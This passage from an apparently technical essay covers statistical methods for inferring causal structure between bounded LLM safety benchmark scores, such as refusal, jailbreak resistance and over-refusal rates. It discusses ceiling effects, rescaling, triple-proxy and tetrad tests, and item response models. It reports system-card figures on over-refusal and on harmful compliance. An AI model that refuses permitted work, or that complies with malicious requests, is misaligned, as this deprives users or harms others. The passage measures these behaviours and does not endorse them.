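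*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to different kinds of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one were highly saturated. Two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, were also highly saturated. Majumdar argues that ambiguous tasks have a ceiling below 100% that no model can exceed. Some refusal benchmarks could have one too, if they include prompts that reasonable people disagree about refusing. But similar scores among the top five models don't prove that a ceiling exists, because later models may score higher.

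In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of single requests that violated the company's policies, with an error of 0.29 points. If an additive curve passed through that score, no model in the panel could exceed its expected score by more than 1.24 points. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98.45% with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking. That gap of 0.6 points is about 0.5 on the logit scale, about as large as the gap between 50% and 62%.

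More recent reports describe a similar situation, though their summaries give no percentages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes over-refusal of sensitive but benign requests as rare, so the rate is near 0. Undesirable responses to single harmful requests were somewhat more common than in other recent Claude models. Anthropic also tested how well a version with reduced safeguards could run a simulated influence campaign, and called the result inconclusive, partly because the test "appears saturated".

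Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again reports rare over-refusal and a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The results varied more when the model used tools as an agent. Among the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. Agentic tests like these may spread scores out more than single-question refusal tests, giving an analyst more variation to work with.

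Adding older and weaker models to the panel spreads the scores out, but it doesn't restore additive noise. A panel of recent models from leading developers may cover only the last few points below the ceiling, where sampling error can account for most of the differences. Including models that refuse only 30% of harmful requests lengthens the curve, which leaves less room for noise within the 0 to 1 range, even though models with middling scores have more noise.

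## Rescaling the scores or modelling unequal noise

When scores cluster near their minimum or maximum, an analyst can change the panel, the scale or the statistical model. Each change deals with some of the unevenness in the noise but may also remove information the test uses to distinguish causal structures.

### Dropping models near a limit

The simplest fix is to drop the models scoring near 0% or 100% and analyse the rest, because the noise is fairly even in the middle of the range. Between 30% and 70%, the standard deviation of the noise varies by only 16% if the noise is constant on the logit scale, and by 8% if it is sampling error.

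But this rule selects models by their scores, which contain noise. Suppose expected refusal rates average 84% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the additive noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. Dropping every model that scored above 90% removes about 19% of the panel. A model with an expected score of exactly 90% stays only if its noise was negative, so those that stay score 2.4 points below the curve on average. The cut changes the correlation between the noise and the expected score from 0 to about −0.20, which violates the additive noise assumption that held for the full panel.

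How much dropping models distorts the test also depends on which score is the cause. If refusal affects jailbreak resistance, dropping models by refusal rate only changes which refusal rates occur in the panel, and the residuals of jailbreak resistance stay independent of refusal rate. If jailbreak resistance affects refusal, the same cut truncates the residuals of refusal rate. Cutting on one score therefore biases the test towards naming that score as the cause.

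A cut can even create dependence between unrelated scores. If the analyst drops a model only when both of its scores are near the ceiling, any remaining model with a very high refusal rate must have a jailbreak resistance score below the cutoff. Dropping a model when either score is near the ceiling avoids this dependence but still truncates the noise.

The cut also removes most of the bend in the curve. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 at 50% and 0.21 at 70%, so the squared slope, which the test uses to separate the two noises, changes by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 7.7 between 50% and 90%.

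Choosing models by something fixed before testing, such as their release date, is safer. If release date is related to the scores only through the hidden cause T, this changes the distribution of T but not of either noise. The analyst can also keep the models at the ceiling and treat 100% as a lower bound on what they would have scored if the ceiling were higher. Economists call this censoring, and Schennach points out that it does not change a median unless the limit reaches the centre of the distribution. A few perfect scores might therefore not affect a curve fitted to medians. But the residuals of those models would still be unknown, so this does not solve the problem for the independence tests.

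Dropping models by score is defensible when only a handful are near a limit and the result stays the same for several different cut-offs.

### The logit

The logit, log(p/(1−p)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If model-specific variation has a constant size in logits, as the earlier examples assumed, this transformation evens it out completely. It has the opposite effect on sampling error, whose standard deviation on the logit scale is about

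1/√(np(1−p)).

With 100 prompts, that is 0.2 at a true rate of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 1.0 at 99%.

A perfect score has an infinite logit. The usual remedy is to add half a count to both the refusals and the non-refusals, so that k refusals out of n prompts become log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). Going from 99 to 100 refusals out of 100 then raises a model's score by 1.1 logits, 28 times as much as the 0.04 it gains by going from 50 to 51. The correction also pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which reduces the actual standard deviation at 99% from 1.0 to about 0.7, still more than three times the standard deviation at 50%.

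The logit also assumes that the limits are 0% and 100%. With the judge who mislabels 3% of refusals and 3% of compliant answers, two models with true refusal rates of 99% and 99.9% have expected recorded rates of 96.1% and 96.9%. The true rates are 2.3 logits apart, but the expected recorded rates are only 0.25 logits apart. If only one of the two benchmarks uses this judge, a relationship that is linear in the true logits will be curved in the recorded ones.

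### The arcsine square root

An older transformation for proportions, arcsin √p, makes the standard deviation of sampling error about 1/(2√n) at every true rate, where n is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts that is 0.05 radians. The approximation is rough near 0% and 100%, and at a true rate of 99% the actual standard deviation is about 0.063.

This transformation doesn't stretch the ends enough to even out model-specific variation. A variation of 0.5 logits becomes 0.125 at a score of 50% but only 0.025 at 99%. The transformed score is also still bounded by 0 and π/2. The next table shows the approximate standard deviation of both kinds of noise combined, for 100 prompts and model-specific variation of 0.5 logits.

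| Expected score | Percentage points | Logit | Arcsine square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.5 | 0.54 | 0.135 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.12 | 0.056 |

Both transformations make the noise much more even than it is in percentages, but not constant. As scores approach the ceiling, the noise shrinks twelvefold in percentages, doubles on the logit scale, and falls by more than half on the arcsine scale.

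No single transformation evens out both kinds of noise. Model-specific variation requires a scale whose slope is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), while sampling error requires 1/√(p(1−p)). An analyst can even out their total with a tailored scale, whose slope is

1/√(p(1−p)/n + τ²p²(1−p)²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the model-specific variation in logits. In the example, this scale makes a percentage point at 99% count 12 times as much as one at 50%. The logit makes it count 25 times as much, and the arcsine square root 5 times.

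The analyst doesn't know τ and has to estimate it from the scatter around a fitted curve, but that scatter also contains noise from the other score. Benchmarks of different lengths need different scales. Evening out the spread also doesn't make the errors independent, because near the ceiling they are still lopsided and take only a few possible values.

More prompts make the choice much easier. With 1,000 prompts, the total noise on the logit scale is 0.50 at a score of 50% and 0.59 at 99%, so the plain logit works nearly as well as the tailored scale.

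### When the repair leaves nothing to test

Suppose that the logit works perfectly. Take the earlier example with two limited scores, where X is the refusal rate, Y is the share of attacks that a model resists, and a common cause T affects both:

logit X = T + d
logit Y = T + e.

Suppose T is normal with variance 1, d and e are normal with variance 0.25, and there are enough prompts to ignore sampling error. If the scores are left as percentages, an analyst with a large panel rejects X → Y, Y → X and the common-cause model, even though the common-cause model is correct. If the scores are converted to logits, all three models fit perfectly.

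The two logits have a correlation of 0.8. Because both are normal and the relationship between them is linear, no number of language models is enough to determine how the noise divides between the two scores.

The logit restores additive noise but also removes identifiability. The test relies on curvature, and here all of the curvature came from the ceiling, so losing it is better than inferring a false causal arrow from it. An analyst who gets a clear answer from percentages but none from logits should believe the logit result.

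### Where information survives

After a logit transform, the scores can be tested for a hidden common cause only if their relationship is still curved or some of the variables are not normally distributed. If the relationship is a straight line, its slope is known to be identifiable if and only if the hidden variable is not normal or neither noise term is normal (Ben-Moshe, 2014, *Identification and Estimation of Errors-in-Variables Using Nonnormality of the Unobserved Regressors*). Combined with the results on curves, this gives the following possibilities.

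| On the logit scale | What can still separate the noises |
|---|---|
| Straight line, T skewed | Third moments |
| Straight line, T symmetrical but not normal | Usually fourth moments, which are harder to estimate |
| Straight line, T normal, neither noise with a normal component | Only the shape of each score's own distribution |
| Straight line, T normal, one noise with a normal component | Nothing |
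| Curve, with noise independent of T | Differences in slope, even if everything is normal |

Skewness is the easiest of these to use. Rescale both logits to mean 0 and variance 1, call them X and Y, and write X = aT + N_X and Y = bT + N_Y. Because T and the two noises are independent,

E(X²Y) = a²b E(T³)
E(XY²) = ab² E(T³).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives a/b, and the correlation gives ab. For example, if the correlation is 0.6 and the two averages are 0.25 and 0.30, then a/b is 0.83, a² is 0.50 and b² is 0.72. The noise variances are therefore 0.50 and 0.28, which suggests a common cause. Skewness in the noise doesn't affect the calculation, because neither noise term appears in both scores.

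The estimates need a lot of data. Ben-Moshe simulated a regression with 1,000 data points per trial and two hidden variables of variance 2, each measured with noise of variance 1. The coefficient being estimated had a true value of 1. A third-moment estimator averaged 1.01, with a standard error of 0.11, when the hidden variables were skewed, and 0.83, with a standard error of 1.47, when they were symmetrical. Even with skewed variables, if the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a panel of 36 language models would give a standard error of about 0.6, which is too large to tell a direct effect from a common cause.

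The third moments can also mislead. Suppose T is normal with variance 1 and each score has normal noise with variance 0.25 before sampling error, as in the example with two limited scores, so the scores contain no information about the noise ratio. The models' true logits average 2, or 88%. The refusal benchmark has 100 prompts and the jailbreak benchmark has 125. On the logit scale, sampling error grows as models approach the ceiling. This adds to both averages, but more to E(X²Y) because the refusal benchmark has fewer prompts. By the approximate formula for sampling error, the calculation returns a noise ratio of about 0.3, although the true ratio is close to 1, and the analyst would wrongly lean towards refusal as the cause.

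Ben-Moshe proves more generally that the coefficients are not identifiable if the dependence of either noise term on the hidden variables is unrestricted. In the proof, Ben-Moshe treats the measured variables as noise-free, changes the coefficients arbitrarily and attributes the whole discrepancy to noise in the outcome. An analyst therefore needs to remove the dependence between the noise and T before using skewness, and the logit doesn't do that when there are few prompts.

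Curvature that remains on the logit scale is more promising, because the theorem of Schennach and Hu then applies even when T is normal. But the curvature must come from the language models, and a judge's errors or an item that no model gets right can also produce it. It makes sense to repeat the analysis on another reasonable scale, such as the probit, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution. If the curvature disappears, the choice of scale probably caused it.

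### Letting the noise change size

Another approach leaves the scores in percentages and drops the requirement of equal noise. Location-scale noise models allow the spread of the effect to change with the cause:

Y = f(X) + g(X)N, with N independent of X and g always positive.

The function g could be proportional to √(p(1−p)), to match sampling error, or to p(1−p), to match model-specific variation. The additive noise model is the special case where g is constant.

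Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* that a location-scale model, despite its flexibility, usually fits in only one direction. For a model that fits from X to Y to fit from Y to X as well, a single distribution of Y would have to solve a differential equation that differs for each value of X. In one simulated pair of variables, the additive model fitted very slightly better in the wrong direction (by 0.001 in log-likelihood), while the location-scale model fitted better in the right direction by 0.155.

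The proof requires variables with no upper or lower limit, which excludes percentages. Schultheiss and Bühlmann give an example of what can go wrong. Let the cause X and the noise both be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + N. Among cases with the same Y, X is again uniform, over a range that depends on Y. In fact

X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2)U,

where U is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y. A location-scale model therefore fits perfectly in both directions. The extra flexibility also makes the score based on normal noise less reliable. With equal noise it produces a tie in this example, but with unequal noise it selects the wrong direction, because only the backward model benefits from a changing spread.

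Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive heteroscedastic errors*, extended the theory to variables with a limited range. They take the distribution of the candidate effect at each value of the candidate cause, then shift and rescale these distributions to the same range. If the shapes still differ, no location-scale model fits in that direction. In the uniform example the shape never changes, so their theorem does not apply. Their condition nearly restates the conclusion, but the analyst can use it to know what to look for.

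The RESQUE method found the right causal direction for 71% of 99 real pairs of variables with known causes, compared with 57% for the best of the four rival methods tested. Each pair had at least a few hundred data points, far more than a panel of developers provides.

Even the right g corrects the size of the noise but not its shape. With 100 prompts, sampling error is symmetrical at a score of 50% but has a skewness of about −1 at 99%. After division by g, the residuals would therefore still depend on X, even though their standard deviation would be the same everywhere. With 1,000 prompts, the skewness at 99% is about −0.3, which would be hard to detect in a small panel.

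Klippert and Marx (2026) report in *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models* that methods that assume symmetrical noise do worse when the noise is skewed. Their alternative, SKEWD, fits a skew-normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with an added parameter for asymmetry. This distribution can represent a skewness of up to about 0.995 in either direction, just enough for the noise at a score of 99%. But SKEWD fits one value of that parameter to the whole panel, while the skewness of sampling error changes along the curve. It also assumes that the noise is unbounded.

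None of these methods detects a hidden common cause. Klippert and Marx assume there is none, as do Xia and colleagues, who leave that case to future work. *A Skewness-Based Criterion for Addressing Heteroscedastic Noise in Causal Discovery* (2024) includes a hidden common cause in a case study, but only to test whether the method still finds the direction between X and Y. It treats the hidden variable as a disturbance that interferes little when the observed variables dominate it.

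With equal noise, two places on the curve are enough to find the confounder model's two unknown variances. If both variances can change along the curve, they can't be found this way, because each new place adds one equation and two unknowns. In the earlier worked example, Var(X | y) was 0.05 where |β| = 0.5 and 0.20 where |β| = 2, and the conclusion was a common cause. With unequal noise, the same figures also fit X → Y, if Var N_Y falls from 0.20 to 0.05 between the two places, and Y → X, if Var N_X rises from 0.05 to 0.20.

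Further assumptions might solve this. In econometrics, *Identification of Nonparametric Monotonic Regression Models with Continuous Nonclassical Measurement Errors* (Hu, Schennach and Shiu, 2021) gives sufficient conditions for identifying a rising or falling curve without an extra measurement, even if the measurement error depends on the hidden variable. Nobody seems to have turned this result into a test for a common cause, and such a test would still have to determine how large each noise is.

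For now, a location-scale model is a reasonable choice when the analyst has other grounds for ruling out a common cause, has several hundred prompts per score and only wants to know the direction of causation. Analysts will have grounds to rule out a common cause for few pairs of safety benchmarks.

### Unknown distortions of the scores

The logit assumes that the analyst knows how benchmarks distort the underlying behaviour. A post-nonlinear model estimates the distortion instead:

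Y = f₂(f₁(X) + N), with N independent of X and f₂ invertible.

Here f₁ is the effect of X, and f₂ is any transformation then applied to the result, such as converting logits to percentages. The noise inside the brackets must be unbounded, but Y itself can be bounded. This suits benchmark scores better than the corresponding condition for location-scale models.

*On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* (Zhang and Hyvärinen, 2012) showed that the direction is identifiable except in five situations. The first is a straight line with normal distributions on the undistorted scale. The second is a straight line with distributions from a family that includes the Gumbel. In the other three, the curve keeps rising or falling but flattens at one end, and the distributions have particular exponential forms. If f₁ is not invertible, the direction is always identifiable under the paper's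 smoothness conditions. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a loose summary of the five situations that includes a linear relationship between symmetrical variables, which is not in the original list.

In the earlier example, where an unlimited capability index and a refusal rate share a common cause, the additive noise model led to the false conclusion that refusal causes capability. The post-nonlinear model avoids this error. It fits in both directions, because it can undo the logistic curve and leave a linear relationship between normally distributed variables, so the analyst correctly concludes that the data can't settle the direction. Fitting this model is therefore a good way to check whether a causal direction found on the percentage scale depends on that scale.

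Zhang and Hyvärinen report that the model found the right direction for all eight data sets in a causality competition. Their procedure trains neural networks to estimate both functions while making the residuals as independent as possible. With only 36 rows, such flexible networks could make almost any direction fit.

The approach has little to offer when the question is about a common cause. The corresponding confounder model would be

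X = φ(u(T) + N_X)
Y = ψ(v(T) + N_Y),

with unknown rising functions φ and ψ. Since φ and ψ can stretch each axis in any way, the distances between scores no longer mean anything, and only the order of the models on each benchmark remains. The shape of each score's own distribution therefore carries no information, and a bend in the scatter plot may disappear when the analyst stretches an axis.

The five invented models from the beginning show how little information the rankings contain. Ranked by refusal rate, the models run from A to E, and ranking them by jailbreak rate reverses that order. Some stretching of the axes puts all five exactly on a straight line, so the data are compatible with no noise in either score. In a real panel, the rankings would disagree in places, which would show that noise exists but would be much weaker evidence of which score contains it. If T and both noises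 are normally distributed and the inner relationships are linear, the rankings determine only one correlation.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list as an open problem the more general question of when the common cause can be learned from two variables that each depend on it and on separate noise in an arbitrary way. Their own method assumes fairly weak noise. An analyst with no idea how either benchmark distorts the underlying behaviour shouldn't expect two scores to reveal a common cause.

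### Treating the scores as categories

A refusal rate from 100 prompts is a count out of 100, so a method for discrete variables might seem more natural. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* presents one that distinguishes six structures: no connection, an effect in either direction, a common cause, and a common cause combined with an effect in either direction. The method doesn't assume additive noise, so it can handle bounded scores.

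However, no amount of such data can distinguish these structures, because any table of joint probabilities can come from X → Y or Y → X, and a hidden variable with enough possible values can also produce it. The method instead estimates which structure would produce the table most often if every probability distribution were drawn at random. It assumes that the distribution of the cause and the distribution of the effect at each value of the cause are drawn separately, with all distributions equally likely. A neural network trained on tables generated this way then classifies new ones.

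On 10,000 test tables drawn under the same assumptions, the network made 2,477 errors when each variable had two categories and 85 when each had ten. With ten categories and more varied random draws, it made about 201. These are good results, but the network received exact probabilities rather than estimates from a sample. Ten categories per score give a table of 100 cells, and a panel of 36 language models would leave at least 64 of them empty.

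Two categories would fit a small panel better, but then the answer depends on where the analyst divides the scores. When the only options are X → Y and Y → X, the paper's likelihood ratio in favour of X → Y simplifies to

P_Y(1 − P_Y) / (P_X(1 − P_X)),

where P_X and P_Y are the shares of models above the dividing line on each score. The formula doesn't contain the association between the scores at all. If both lines are at the median, the ratio is exactly 1. If 90% of models are above the line for refusal and 60% are above the line for jailbreak resistance, it is 2.7 in favour of refusal as the cause. Moving the refusal line to the median would reverse the preference.

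The random draws also suit unordered categories better than scores. They treat the jailbreak rates of models that refuse 80–90% of harmful requests as unrelated to those of models that refuse 90–100%, although the two groups should behave similarly. The method would make more sense for a very large panel and a naturally categorical variable, such as the type of safety training.

### Choosing a repair

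The logit works well as long as sampling error is small compared with the differences between language models. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, np(1−p) should be at least 16. Sampling error is then at most 0.25 logits and increases the total noise by no more than 12%. Scores up to 80% meet this condition with 100 prompts, and scores up to about 98% meet it with 1,000.

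The table uses these figures and should change if the model-specific variation turns out to be much larger or smaller. Apart from the middle range, it lists only scores above 50%. The advice for a score near 0% is the same as for a score equally close to 100%, so a jailbreak rate of 2% belongs in the same row as a refusal rate of 98%. If the two benchmarks fall in different rows, each score can have its own scale.

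| Most scores | Prompts | Reasonable choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–70% | 100 or more | Percentages | The curve may hardly bend in this range |
| 70–80% | About 100 | Logit | A straight line with normal distributions leaves nothing to test |
| 70–98% | 1,000 or more | Logit | The same |
| 80–96% | About 100 | Tailored scale, with the logit as a check | The result depends on an estimate of the model-specific variation |
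| Above 96% | About 100 | More prompts or a harder benchmark | New test runs; the arcsine square root would even out the sampling error, but the scores would still be mostly noise |
| Above 98% | 1,000 or more | Tailored scale, or more prompts if many scores are perfect | A few answers decide the order of the models |

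## Using three or more benchmarks, or single responses

Two scores aren't enough to separate N_X from N_Y when the size of the noise changes along the curve. A third benchmark can supply the missing information, and it removes the need to assume additive noise. The noise in each score can then depend on the hidden cause T, but the three scores must be independent of each other among models with the same T.

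### What a third score adds

Take the linear case first. Let X be the refusal rate, Y the share of attacks that a model resists and Z the over-refusal rate, all on the logit scale and rescaled to variance 1. Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.6, X and Z at 0.5, and Y and Z at 0.4. If T causes all three, with loadings a, b and c, then

ab = 0.6, ac = 0.5, bc = 0.4.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75. Similarly, b² = 0.48 and c² = 0.33. Noise therefore makes up 25% of the variance of X and 52% of the variance of Y. Without Z, any noise share in X from 0 to 64% fits the correlation of 0.6 equally well. The calculation doesn't require curved relationships or skewed variables, so it works even when every variable is normal.

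The squared loadings also serve the same purpose as the noise ratio. If Y and Z correlated at 0.3 instead of 0.4, a² would be exactly 1. X would then contain no noise and would explain why Y and Z are correlated.

But three scores provide only a weak test, because the model has three unknowns and three correlations to fit, so it nearly always fits exactly. It fails only when the fit requires impossible values. For example, a correlation of 0.2 between Y and Z would give a² = 1.5, and T can't account for 150% of the variance of X. A direct link can therefore go unnoticed. Suppose the true squared loadings are all 0.5 and a direct link between refusal and attack resistance adds 0.1 to their correlation. The correlations are then 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the model without a direct link fits them perfectly, with squared loadings of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.42.

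The estimates are also rough. With 36 independent models and normal variables, the standard error of a² in the original example is about 0.23, so the noise share in X could easily be zero or a half.

### Three scores with uneven noise

Hu and Schennach (2008), in *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models*, did away with both the straight lines and the additive noise. Under their conditions, the joint distribution of three measurements determines the distribution of T and the distribution of each measurement at every value of T. The noise can shrink near a ceiling, become lopsided or change shape. Deaner (2022), in *Controlling for Latent Confounding with Triple Proxies*, restates the conditions, which apart from some technical requirements on the densities are:

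- **Independence.** The three measurements are independent of each other given T.
- **Injectivity.** For two of the measurements, different distributions of T always produce different distributions of the measurement.
- **Distinctness.** Any two values of T give different distributions of the third measurement.
- **Centring.** For one measurement, some known summary of its distribution, such as the mean or median, equals T at every value of T.

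Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A shared judge, shared prompts or a second hidden cause that affects two of the scores would violate it, and so would most direct effects between the scores. A direct effect is compatible with independence only if what one score measures accounts for all the dependence, so that T is that score apart from a little noise.

Injectivity fails if a benchmark is so easy that all models above some level of T have the same distribution of scores. Strictly speaking, it fails for every benchmark with a finite number of prompts if T is continuous. For example, a score out of 100 has only 101 possible values, which is too few to distinguish all the possible distributions of T. *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (2025) shows that three measurements can be enough with less injectivity or none, but the version without injectivity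 needs stronger assumptions elsewhere.

Distinctness is much easier to satisfy. Deaner points out that the third measurement can be a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a model resists a particular attack, as long as the probability of a yes changes with T.

Centring only sets the units of T. If the expected refusal rate keeps rising with the hidden cause, an analyst can define T as that rate, and the centring condition then holds by definition. Without centring, the analyst learns everything about T except how to label its values, however much data there is. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) notes that a smooth rising transformation common to all the measurements cannot be distinguished from a relabelling of the hidden variable. The analyst doesn't need the labels to find out whether a common cause exists.

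A small example shows how the method recovers something nobody observed. Suppose half the models in a very large panel have a high T and half a low T, and the analyst records only whether each score is above or below a line. For each cell, the table gives the share of all models that are in it, then the share of all models that are in it and also above the line on the third benchmark.

| Refusal | Attack resistance | Share of all models | Of these, above the line on the third benchmark |
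|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | 0.39 | 0.264 |
| Above | Below | 0.16 | 0.091 |
| Below | Above | 0.16 | 0.076 |
| Below | Below | 0.29 | 0.119 |

If we write each column of shares as a two-by-two matrix, with refusal in the rows and attack resistance in the columns, and multiply the second matrix by the inverse of the first, the result has eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.4. These are the probabilities that a high-T model and a low-T model, respectively, score above the line on the third benchmark. The eigenvectors, scaled to add up to 1, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), so 90% of high-T models and 20% of low-T models are above the line for refusal. Hu and Schennach's proof does the same with densities instead of tables.

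### Kruskal's theorem

When T has a finite number of levels, r, a 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a condition under which three scores are enough. The theorem applies to scores divided into bands. The Kruskal rank of a score is the largest k such that, for any k levels of T, the score's distributions at those levels are linearly independent. If the three ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, the share of models at each level and the distribution of every score at each level are unique, apart from the order of the levels.

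With three levels, the ranks must add up to at least 8. Two of the scores can have rank 3 each, which is the discrete form of injectivity. The third score then needs only rank 2, which means that no two levels give it the same distribution, as in the distinctness condition. If the two highest levels give the same distribution because both are at that benchmark's ceiling, its rank drops to 1 and the theorem no longer applies. Two scores aren't enough, however many bands they have. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) cites Kruskal's remark that a two-way table has no unique solution once there are two or more levels.

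The test depends on how many levels T is assumed to have. If T could have any number of levels, an analyst could give every combination of the three scores its own level, and the scores would be independent given T regardless of how they actually arose. With few levels, the common-cause hypothesis can be tested. In the example above, if the third score had three bands instead of two, the analyst could repeat the calculation for each band and should get the same eigenvectors every time. But three scores with three bands each give 27 cells, and a panel of 36 models would leave most cells with one model or none.

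The continuous version is no less demanding. Schennach explains that nearly every realistic case involves inverting an operator whose eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to zero, so small errors in the estimated densities become large errors in the answer. Researchers therefore choose a formula for each unknown function in practice and fit its coefficients. She warns that a solution may then look unique only because of the formulas they chose.

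### Four scores must agree

A fourth score allows a real test of the linear model. Let W be the share of harmful agent tasks that a model refuses. If T is the only reason that the four scores correlate, each correlation is a product of two loadings, and so

r_XY r_ZW = r_XZ r_YW = r_XW r_YZ,

because all three products equal the product of the four loadings. Statisticians call the differences between these products tetrad differences. The next table keeps the earlier correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and adds correlations of 0.45 between X and W and 0.36 between Y and W. The cases differ only in the correlation between Z and W, which is 0.30 in one and 0.50 in the other.

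| Product | Z and W correlate at 0.30 | Z and W correlate at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| r_XY × r_ZW | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 |
| r_XZ × r_YW | 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 |
| r_XW × r_YZ | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

In effect, the test checks whether different sets of three scores give the same loadings. In the passing case, the squared loading of X is 0.75 whichever two other scores the analyst uses to calculate it. In the failing case, using Z and W gives 0.45.

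A failure of this kind means that either Z and W share something besides T, or X and Y do. A fifth score would help identify which pair is responsible, because the analyst could then drop a score from each pair in turn and test the remaining four. Adding more scores of this kind would not reveal what the pair shares, though, because a direct link in either direction, a second hidden cause and a shared judge would all raise the same correlation.

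Passing all three equations doesn't show that the four scores share one hidden cause. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), the equations also hold when one hidden cause affects three scores and another affects the fourth, however the two causes are related. Suppose X, Y and Z depend on caution, while W is a knowledge test that depends on capability with a loading of 0.8. If caution and capability correlate at 0.65, W behaves exactly as if it had a loading of 0.52 on caution, and the passing column would look the same. Adding a single capability benchmark to three safety benchmarks therefore can't show that the common cause is capability. If each cause instead affects two scores, exactly one of the equations holds.

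The test needs more models than most panels have. Two of the products in the table differ by 0.12. With 36 independent models and normally distributed variables, the standard error of that difference is about 0.09, and the difference reaches two standard errors at about 85 models. Weak correlations also make the test uninformative, since products near zero are nearly equal whatever the cause. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) shows that the usual p-values rely on at least one of the four correlations in a tetrad difference being nonzero.

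### When difficulty looks like a second cause

The four-score test assumes that each score is a linear function of the shared cause T, so raw percentages can fail it even when T is the only common cause. Suppose T is normal with variance 1 and completely determines every score. Two easy benchmarks have logits of 2T + 3 and average 87%, and two hard ones have logits of 2T − 3 and average 13%. The easy benchmarks correlate perfectly with each other, as do the hard ones, but in percentages an easy and a hard benchmark correlate at only 0.43. This is because the easy benchmarks mainly separate weak models, since strong models all score near 100%, while the hard benchmarks mainly separate strong models, since weak models all score near 0%.

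The three products are then 1, 0.18 and 0.18. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain a table of correlations, would give two factors. An analyst might call them "basic safety" and "advanced safety", although only one hidden variable exists. On the logit scale, all the correlations are 1 and the spurious factor disappears, but with few prompts the logit greatly increases the noise in scores near 0% and 100%.

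A single curved relationship does not invalidate the equations. According to *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020), they still hold if three of the scores are linear and normal and the fourth is an arbitrary function of such a score, because the fourth score's correlations with the others all shrink by the same factor. The equations can fail when two or more benchmarks have similarly curved relationships. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) extends the test to nonlinear relationships and reduces to the ordinary version for normal variables. For benchmark scores, modeling the ceiling directly seems simpler.

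### Modelling single responses

Item response models do this by using each answer instead of the total score. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a model m gives the safe response to prompt j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(T_m − b_j))).

Here T_m is the language model's hidden trait. The difficulty b_j is the level of the trait at which a safe response has a 50% probability, and the discrimination a_j is how sharply that probability changes around this level. A model with T = 1 gives the safe response 73% of the time on a prompt with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The rate is 95% if the discrimination is 3 instead, and 27% with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.

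The formula can't give a probability above 1, so the ceiling no longer conflicts with the noise. Sampling error needs no separate correction, since each answer is random with a known probability. With 100 prompts of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the standard error of a model's trait is 0.2 where the expected score is 50% and 1.0 where it is 99%, just as on the logit scale. But the formula can also be used to choose better prompts. Only 20 prompts of difficulty 4.6 and discrimination 2 would measure the model at 99% with a standard error of 0.22.

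However, the formula sets the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%, and a judge who mislabels some answers changes both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried adding a floor for each prompt. By one of their two measures of fit, this improved the model for HarmBench but not for the other seven benchmarks. They suspect the improvement for HarmBench reflects a lenient judge. When they also added a ceiling for each prompt, the fitting procedure failed on several benchmarks.

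A panel of language models is also small for this method. The paper fitted each benchmark separately to two halves of its panel and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding prior distributions, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

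Fitting one trait per benchmark removes most of the sampling error, but a single correlation between two traits still doesn't reveal how much model-specific variation each contains. To make progress, the analyst can put the traits from four benchmarks through the four-score test, or give each response two hidden sources:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_j T_m + c_j S_m − d_j))).

S is a trait that affects only one benchmark, so it serves as N_X. In the linear version of this model, even two benchmarks can be enough to separate T from S if the prompts within each one mix them in different proportions. The correlations between benchmarks show how strongly each prompt depends on T relative to the others, and only one split between T and S then fits the correlations within a benchmark. If all of a benchmark's prompts mix T and S in the same proportion, or if it has no S, the split remains undetermined.

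### Dependence left over after the trait

An item response model with one trait, T, implies that an AI model's answers to different prompts are independent once T is known. Suppose that among AI models with the same T, 80% give the safe response to one prompt and 70% to another. Then 56% should give the safe response to both. If 66% do, the two prompts share something that T doesn't capture.

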